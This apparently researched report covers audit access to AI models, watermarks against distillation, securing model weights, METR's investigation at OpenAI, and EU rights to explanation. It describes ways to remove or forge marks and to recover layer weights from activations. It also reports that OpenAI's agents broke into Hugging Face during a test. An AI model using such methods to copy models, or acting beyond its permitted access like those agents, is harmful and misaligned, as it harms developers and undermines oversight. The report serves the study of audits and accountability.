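The comparison is unfair to the green list, which needs far more text than 20 answers to arithmetic problems. Each rate also comes from only 100 trials, so a measured false alarm rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even so, the method needs far fewer queries than a statistical mark, and it survived three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student less accurate. However, the copiers in these tests didn't know what to look for, and a strange equation that recurs in a tenth of the traces could attract attention.

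A separate rewrite is meant to spoil the traces as training data. It restates the reasoning in "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". The table shows students' accuracy after training on different versions of the teacher's output:

| Student and test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
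| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The rewritten traces were barely more useful to a student than no reasoning at all, while the teacher's own GSM8K score rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the 120-billion-parameter rewriter corrected some of the 7-billion-parameter teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no stronger model to make such corrections. The Llama 3B student still reached 30.2% when the teacher rewrote its own traces. With a 120-billion-parameter model as both teacher and rewriter, the student's score fell from 54.5% to 19.9%, and the teacher's score barely fell.

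Ma and colleagues found that an older paraphrasing program could not repair the traces. They did not try asking a capable language model to rewrite the traces in plain words, or adding reinforcement learning after distillation. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, rewriting in plain words undid similar changes of style.

The bigger problem is that the instruction requires the rewriter to make the reasoning unclear to non-specialists, who include most patients and loan applicants. Another language model rated the result nearly as readable as the original (3.73 out of 5, against 3.96), but that is not evidence that a layperson could follow it. The hidden statement does much less harm, although one trace in ten would contain an equation unrelated to the question.

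### How marks fail

**Long contexts.** A scheme can base each division of the vocabulary on several preceding tokens instead of one, which makes repeated combinations rarer and the pattern harder for a student to learn. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained students on 200,000 marked questions and answers. The inherited green-list mark was unmistakable when the scheme used one preceding token, but they could not find it in a million tokens when the scheme used three.

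They got a similar result for SynthID-Text, a scheme from Google DeepMind. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and chooses between them in a knockout tournament decided by values computed from the key. The mark passed to students when the scheme used one preceding token, but not when it used two. Some other schemes of this kind may do better. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that their mark passes to a student through distillation.

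Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that code generally carries less of the mark than other text because so much of it has to be exact. Coding is also one of the skills copiers most want.

When Pan and colleagues ran the training data through an ordinary paraphraser, a green-list mark based on two preceding tokens disappeared, while one based on a single preceding token became much weaker but remained detectable. More targeted methods, which first estimate the mark's rules, removed the marks in every test, and one of these methods left the student about as capable as before.

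A copier who combines several sources dilutes each one's mark. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) could still detect a mark in all four models it tested when marked text made up 3.3% of the training tokens. But its standard, a p-value below 0.05, is too weak to support an accusation, because one in 20 models that weren't trained on marked text would also meet it.

Sander and colleagues gave a student a second round of training on human-written text. The typical p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, so the mark was weaker but still clear.

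A student that has learned a mark can reveal enough for someone else to forge it. *DITTO* (2025) demonstrates this by making an unrelated model produce text that appears to carry the target's mark. Someone could use such text to frame a competitor.

A student can also inherit a mark from chatbot answers that people have posted online, even if its developers did nothing wrong. An inherited mark shows that marked text was in the training data, but not who collected it or whether they broke any rules.

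### Who holds the key

An owner who can choose the key after seeing the evidence can make almost any model look like a copy. At a threshold of $z = 4$, someone who tries 100,000 keys on a model that isn't a copy should expect about three of them to match. The owner therefore needs to deposit the key with a neutral party before any dispute, and that party should run the test.

Anthropic introduced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, to comply with the EU's AI Act, not to catch copiers. The mark carries no information about the user, so it could not link a copy to an account. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, though for six older ones the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the sampling settings. Regulators, independent researchers and certain other organizations can apply to use the detector, which is in private preview.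 It checks a piece of text, but testing a student model also requires control over prompts and repetition.

Outsiders without the key can't determine for certain whether a model's output is marked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude models to copy a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. Under a mark like SynthID-Text, the choice should depend on the digits just before it. When only the last digit changed, the share of Claude Fable 5.1's answers naming the fruit it chose most often varied by 57 percentage points. The equivalent share varied by 12 points for Sonnet 5 and 7 for Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic listed neither model as marked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

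By November, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's variation had risen to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's, but Haiku 4.5's was still only 13 points. Desyatirikov thinks a watermark is the most likely explanation for Fable's pattern. The pattern doesn't prove there is one, since an unmarked open model varied by 59 points in a similar test.

The owner also needs access to the suspect model. If a laboratory keeps a copy for internal use, nobody outside can test it.

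### Whether a mark could mislead an auditor

For someone who needs an explanation, a good statistical mark is much better than deliberately altered reasoning, because the text stays readable and a wrongly suspected researcher gets the same answers as everyone else. But a surrogate trained on marked text can inherit the mark along with the model's real behavior.

Nobody seems to have measured how much marking affects explanations. The closest evidence is from Sander and colleagues, who found that marking did not change their student models' benchmark scores. This suggests that marking doesn't reduce accuracy, but it is only weak evidence about fidelity or attributions. Desyatirikov's results for Sonnet 5 suggest that a mark can greatly change individual word choices when several words are equally suitable.

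*TextSeal* describes SynthID-Text and some similar schemes as "distortion-free", meaning that each token keeps its original probability when averaged over random keys. But an auditor usually sees output generated with only one key or a few. In one such scheme, Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, so an auditor would learn nothing by repeating a prompt. SynthID-Text's answers still vary, but the key can favor the same word each time.

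Suppose a model would approve or refuse a loan with equal probability before a green-list mark is added. If "approve" is green after the preceding word and "refuse" is red, a bonus of 2 raises the probability of approval to 88%, and repeating the prompt does not remove this bias. If the applicant's name came immediately before the decision, each name would produce a different green list, which would distort a comparison of men and women. The auditor can reduce the problem by putting the same words before the decision for every applicant, then repeating the whole test with several different wordings.

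## Giving auditors and affected people explanations without giving away the model

An outsider can take a model's weights or imitate its behavior. Measures that prevent one may do little to prevent the other, so a provider deciding what to show an auditor has to consider each risk separately.

### Stolen weights and copied behavior

A copying campaign of 16 million exchanges, the number Anthropic reported in February 2026, would collect 64 GB of text if each exchange contained 1,000 tokens and each token took up 4 bytes. That much text fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB.

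What someone can do with the files matters more than their size. Someone with 64 GB of text still needs a capable base model and the means to train it, and ends up with a student that resembles the teacher on the subjects the text covers. Someone with the weights has the model itself, including abilities that its answers never revealed. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), a thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief can also use the model without restrictions, and the developer can't monitor or ban users of the stolen copy.

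Copying a model through queries is much easier. RAND's short guide *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of this kind of copying as low to moderate when a provider has no safeguards such as query limits.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a different kind of attacker. This is according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a nation state that has made the model a priority target. RAND's estimates of what each attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion, so the levels are more useful as a shared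 vocabulary than as a measurement.

Security specialists still use the five levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for data centers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the levels to know-how, meaning the methods that make one developer's models better than another's.

Most people who work with a model's weights never need to read them in full, so RAND suggests interfaces that let people use the weights but make copying difficult. Because the weights are large, a limit on outgoing data also makes copying them out slow. If an audit room lets out 100 MB of results a day, moving 1,000 GB of weights would take about 27 years.

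The same limit does little to stop someone from copying the model's behavior. A day's allowance of 100 MB would hold about 4,000 reasoning traces of 6,000 tokens each, and Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a student model by training it on only 1,000 traces. A provider therefore has to control what kind of data the auditor takes away, as well as how much.

### Which tests need more than answers

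Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for letting auditors look inside a model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the gradients, the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) and the ability to fine-tune, or train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as its training data and the developer's own test results. Different tests need different parts of this:

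| What the auditor gets | Tests it allows | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Test sets; attacks written by hand or developed on another model | Failures that the auditor thought to look for |
| Token probabilities | Searches guided by small changes in probability | Harmful answers that are close to appearing |
| Gradients | Automated searches for inputs that make the model fail | Prompts that look like gibberish and that no person would try |
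| Activations and weights | Studies of the model's internal workings | Information that the model uses but does not mention |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on a few examples | Suppressed abilities |
| Documents, code and data | Reviews of how the developer built and tested the model | The origin of a fault, and gaps in the developer's tests |

A gradient shows which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so a search over text uses gradients to pick promising replacements and then tries them. Attackers who lack a closed model's gradients often run this search on an open model and send the results to the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that this produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with only a public API is therefore limited to the same indirect methods as an attacker.

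Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, can help an auditor who wants to know whether the model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can find cases of pandering but can't show that there are no others. With access to activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no such classifier succeeds, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to users' politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless answers, but it isn't proof, because the model may store the information in a form the classifier can't read. A successful classifier doesn't prove pandering either, since a model can encode a user's politics without using them in its answers.

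Fine-tuning finds abilities that no prompt brings out, such as the hidden Korean of Lee and colleagues' bilingual model.

A developer's documents help an auditor decide where to look. If they show that the human raters all came from one social group, the auditor can test for that group's biases. If they show that the developer has already tested the model thoroughly for one danger, the auditor can spend the time on another. Documents can also show whether a fault comes from the model or from a filter around it.

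The case for deeper access depends on how well the deeper tests work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for studying a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody knows how to analyze a large model thoroughly. More access doesn't always mean better evidence. For example, Chlenski and colleagues learned more about a model's reasons by deleting sentences from its prompts than by reading its attention weights.

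*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box testing. It argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it works on every type of model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. But the auditor can't see how the system behaves in practice if the provider secretly alters the answers the auditor receives. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since neither treats black-box access as enough for every question.

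### Developers' objections

Developers worry first that an audit will leak the model or their trade secrets. A leak could also harm the public if it spreads a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they admit that a developer may find it harder to enforce confidentiality on auditors than on its own staff, unless the law supports it.

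RAND's 2026 report strengthens the developers' case on know-how. Some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and no limit on outgoing data would prevent that. An auditor who works for several competing developers could carry an idea from one to another without meaning to.

Some developers have also disputed that deeper access is useful. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the EU in 2021, said that methods such as testing inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than access to its source code. They call Google's claim unsubstantiated.

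The other objection is cost. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the work used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided. Nine OpenAI researchers also spent time answering questions. The $400,000 is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but a smaller developer might struggle to pay it, especially for several auditors a year. Building software that lets outsiders run white-box tests safely would take additional engineering work.

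### Between a public API and a copy of the weights

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. In their comparison, this access is enough to run every white-box test they list. Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to provide something close to it.

A provider can vet a named researcher and give them an account with higher usage limits, unaltered answers and, if the study needs them, log-probabilities or a version of the model without filters. The researcher can then compare how the model treats different groups, or delete sentences from an input one at a time to see how the answer changes, without being flagged for copying the model. Developers have given researchers this kind of access to leading models for years.

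The account exposes only the model's behavior, but it can expose a lot of it. OpenAI eventually allowed METR to process 400 million tokens a minute. The 16 billion tokens in the copying campaign described above would take 40 minutes at that rate. METR used the capacity to analyze records of the incident, and the limit presumably covered both the text METR sent and the text it received. Still, a limit that high can't prevent copying, so the provider has to rely on knowing who the auditor is and on a contract that forbids using the answers to train a competing model.

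The provider can run an auditor's code alongside the model and send back the results. Casper and colleagues describe one version in which auditors receive a mock model and mock data, use them to write tests, and submit the tests for the provider to run on the real model.

Raw activations are dangerous to return, because they can reveal weights. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers $a$ by a table of weights $W$:

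$$z = Wa$$

Suppose an auditor can read both $a$ and $z$ for one layer. Each token of text supplies one such pair. If the auditor collects as many independent pairs as $a$ has numbers, and arranges them as the columns of two tables, $A$ and $Z$, then:

$$W = ZA^{-1}$$

If a layer turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others, someone who sees both sets of numbers while the model processes about 3,000 words of text could recover the layer's nearly 17 million weights, apart from rounding errors. This doesn't work for an attacker who sees only the model's final output, because the numbers between layers are hidden.

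The raw activations would take up about 67 MB at two bytes per number, twice the size of the weights they reveal. A limit on outgoing data therefore slows this attack too, but a better precaution is to return only what the test needs, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers challenge a particular request and have someone else decide whether it is safe.

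OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 let customers train the model further without seeing its weights. But building a secure interface that allows every white-box test remains an open research problem.

**On-site work.** An auditor who works at the developer's premises can use any tool on the full model, on machines that the developer controls. The auditor can learn more this way than through any remote interface, and can ask staff to explain what the records mean. The developer can easily protect the weights, but the auditor may still leave with know-how. Other industries accept the inconvenience of such visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. OpenAI, a leading AI developer, has accepted on-site work by METR, although METR did not get white-box access to a model.

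Some secure processors can keep a program's memory encrypted, even from the machine's operator, and produce a signed statement of which program is running. A provider could load its weights into such a processor, and an auditor could load a set of tests. The processor would release only the results that both had agreed on. This also protects the auditor, because the provider can't see the tests and so can't prepare the model for them.

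The auditor learns whatever the agreed program calculates and has evidence that the program ran. But researchers have repeatedly found flaws in this kind of hardware, and it can't protect the model if the agreed results reveal too much, as raw activations would. Cloud companies already sell access to such processors, but no published audit of a frontier model appears to have relied on them.

**Cryptographic proofs.** A provider can publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights $w$ without revealing them. If $r$ is a secret random number, the commitment is:

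$$c = \text{Commit}(w, r)$$

For each answer $y$ to an input $x$, the provider then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows some $w$ and $r$ that match $c$ and satisfy $y = f_w(x)$. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

With a proof for each answer, an auditor would learn that the same model produced every answer, unaltered. That would rule out the secret changes that providers may make for accounts they suspect of copying. The proofs would not explain why the model gave an answer, or show that ordinary customers use the same model unless those customers also receive proofs. A copier could still train on the answers. The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. No published audit of a frontier model seems to have used such proofs.

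### What OpenAI let METR see

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents behaved, and METR published the terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Visits | Three researchers, six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
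| Models | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis; no queries to the research model mainly responsible |
| Internal systems | No direct access, but METR could ask for more data |
| Payment | None, apart from API credits |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Quotation | At most 30 excerpts of raw reasoning |

OpenAI's customers see only summaries of a model's reasoning, but METR read the full text and paraphrased most of what it couldn't quote. This is a sensible compromise because 30 excerpts are too few to be useful as training data.

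The ban on queries was a more serious limitation. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't change one detail of their situation and see whether they behaved differently. Without that test, an auditor can't establish which of a model's stated reasons affected its behavior.

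An auditor who works from records also depends on whoever selects them. On its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 selected with a simpler, broader search. To check the larger set, METR drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to its transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor given a selection of records could make a similar check.

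METR also wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where the report noted it. This statement is useful because readers can't see what was removed. But an investigator who needs a company's permission to return is less independent than one with a legal right to enter.

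Shortly before its first visit, METR had called for broader access than it got. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Staff who talk to auditors also need to know what they may share. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute that account. One reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right, but a written list of what employees may tell an auditor would reduce the risk of another such dispute.

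### Auditors under the White House accord and the EU code

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September, promising to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

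The promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the listed commitments specifies what the auditors will be able to see. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who can only send prompts could test some of this, but would need internal records like the ones METR received to find out what a company's own agents have been doing.

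The companies will also choose and hire their own auditors. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but Casper and colleagues note that American law sets standards for their independence and an official board oversees them. AI auditors have no equivalent standards or oversight. Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit report state what access the auditor had, and the accord's auditors could do this without a new law. Readers could then tell whether "no problems found" came from a week of prompts or from a study of the model's internals.

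The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), gives more detail about access. Signing is voluntary. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should have qualified outside evaluators test them, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. After release, developers should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. This access would answer many questions about the model's behavior and is similar to the vetted account described earlier.

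### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A person refused a loan or a phone contract has a narrower question than an auditor, and in the EU has a legal right to an answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how that right fits with trade secret protection.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency refused to tell her more than it already had, saying the rest was a trade secret.

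The agency's explanation to CK was hard to believe. The agency said that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act. CK then went to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose.

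The expert's list included the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Anyone with that material could have rebuilt the scoring system.

The Court of Justice instead ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a short, easily understood form. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

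This suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and an exact one can reveal a whole linear score, as the lender's letters showed. The Court didn't say how precise the figures must be, so a company may be able to round them.

The words "actually applied" matter for anyone who explains a model through a simpler surrogate, because the surrogate can reach the same answers in a different way. A company that explains its decisions like this should check whether the surrogate reaches its answers in the same way as the real model. Otherwise, it may give applicants a clear account of a procedure it didn't use.

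A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the affected person's rights and decides how much that person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access when it would reveal a business secret.

This arrangement lets CK receive a short explanation while a court checks it by examining the formula in confidence. But the process is slow, and few people would spend years on a dispute over a phone contract. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the first Austrian judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna for a decision.

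### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision made with an AI system can ask whoever used the system to clearly explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

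AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect beside the GDPR. It should still help in some cases, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, while the GDPR right that CK relied on concerns decisions made solely by automated means. If a bank employee reads a score and then refuses a loan, Article 86 could apply even if the GDPR right doesn't. The consumer federation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively.

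It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 did not change Article 86, so on paper the right applies now. But the amended Article 113 postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation under the article before then. Someone refused credit today has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

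### The least access that answers each question

Chlenski and colleagues recommend a "principle of least privilege" for studying closed models, under which a test should require no more access than the claim it supports. The same principle works for audits and explanations. Nobody in this table needs to take away a copy of the weights:

| Who is asking | Question | Least access that answers it | What could leak |
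|---|---|---|---|
| A person affected by a decision | Why did I get this result, and what would change it? | The data used, the main reasons and a rounded change that would alter the result | The rough position of the boundary |
| A court or data protection authority | Is the explanation true, and is the secrecy justified? | The scoring rule and relevant records, in confidence | The rule, if officials break confidentiality |
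| A researcher studying bias | Does the model treat groups differently? | A vetted account with unaltered answers and enough queries | Behavior on the subjects tested |
| An auditor explaining a language model's answers | Which parts of the input mattered? | The same account, with log-probabilities | Better training data for a copy |
| A safety auditor | Does the model have a suppressed ability? | Fine-tuning on the provider's machines, with only test results returned | Some information about the ability |
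| A reviewer of a developer's methods | Where did this fault come from? | Documents and training data, read on site | Know-how |
| An incident investigator | What did the model do, and why? | Complete records, staff interviews and queries to the model involved | Know-how and raw reasoning |
| A regulator | Is the model that customers use the one that auditors tested? | Signed hardware statements or cryptographic proofs, for customers' answers as well as auditors' | Little beyond the answers, if the method is sound |
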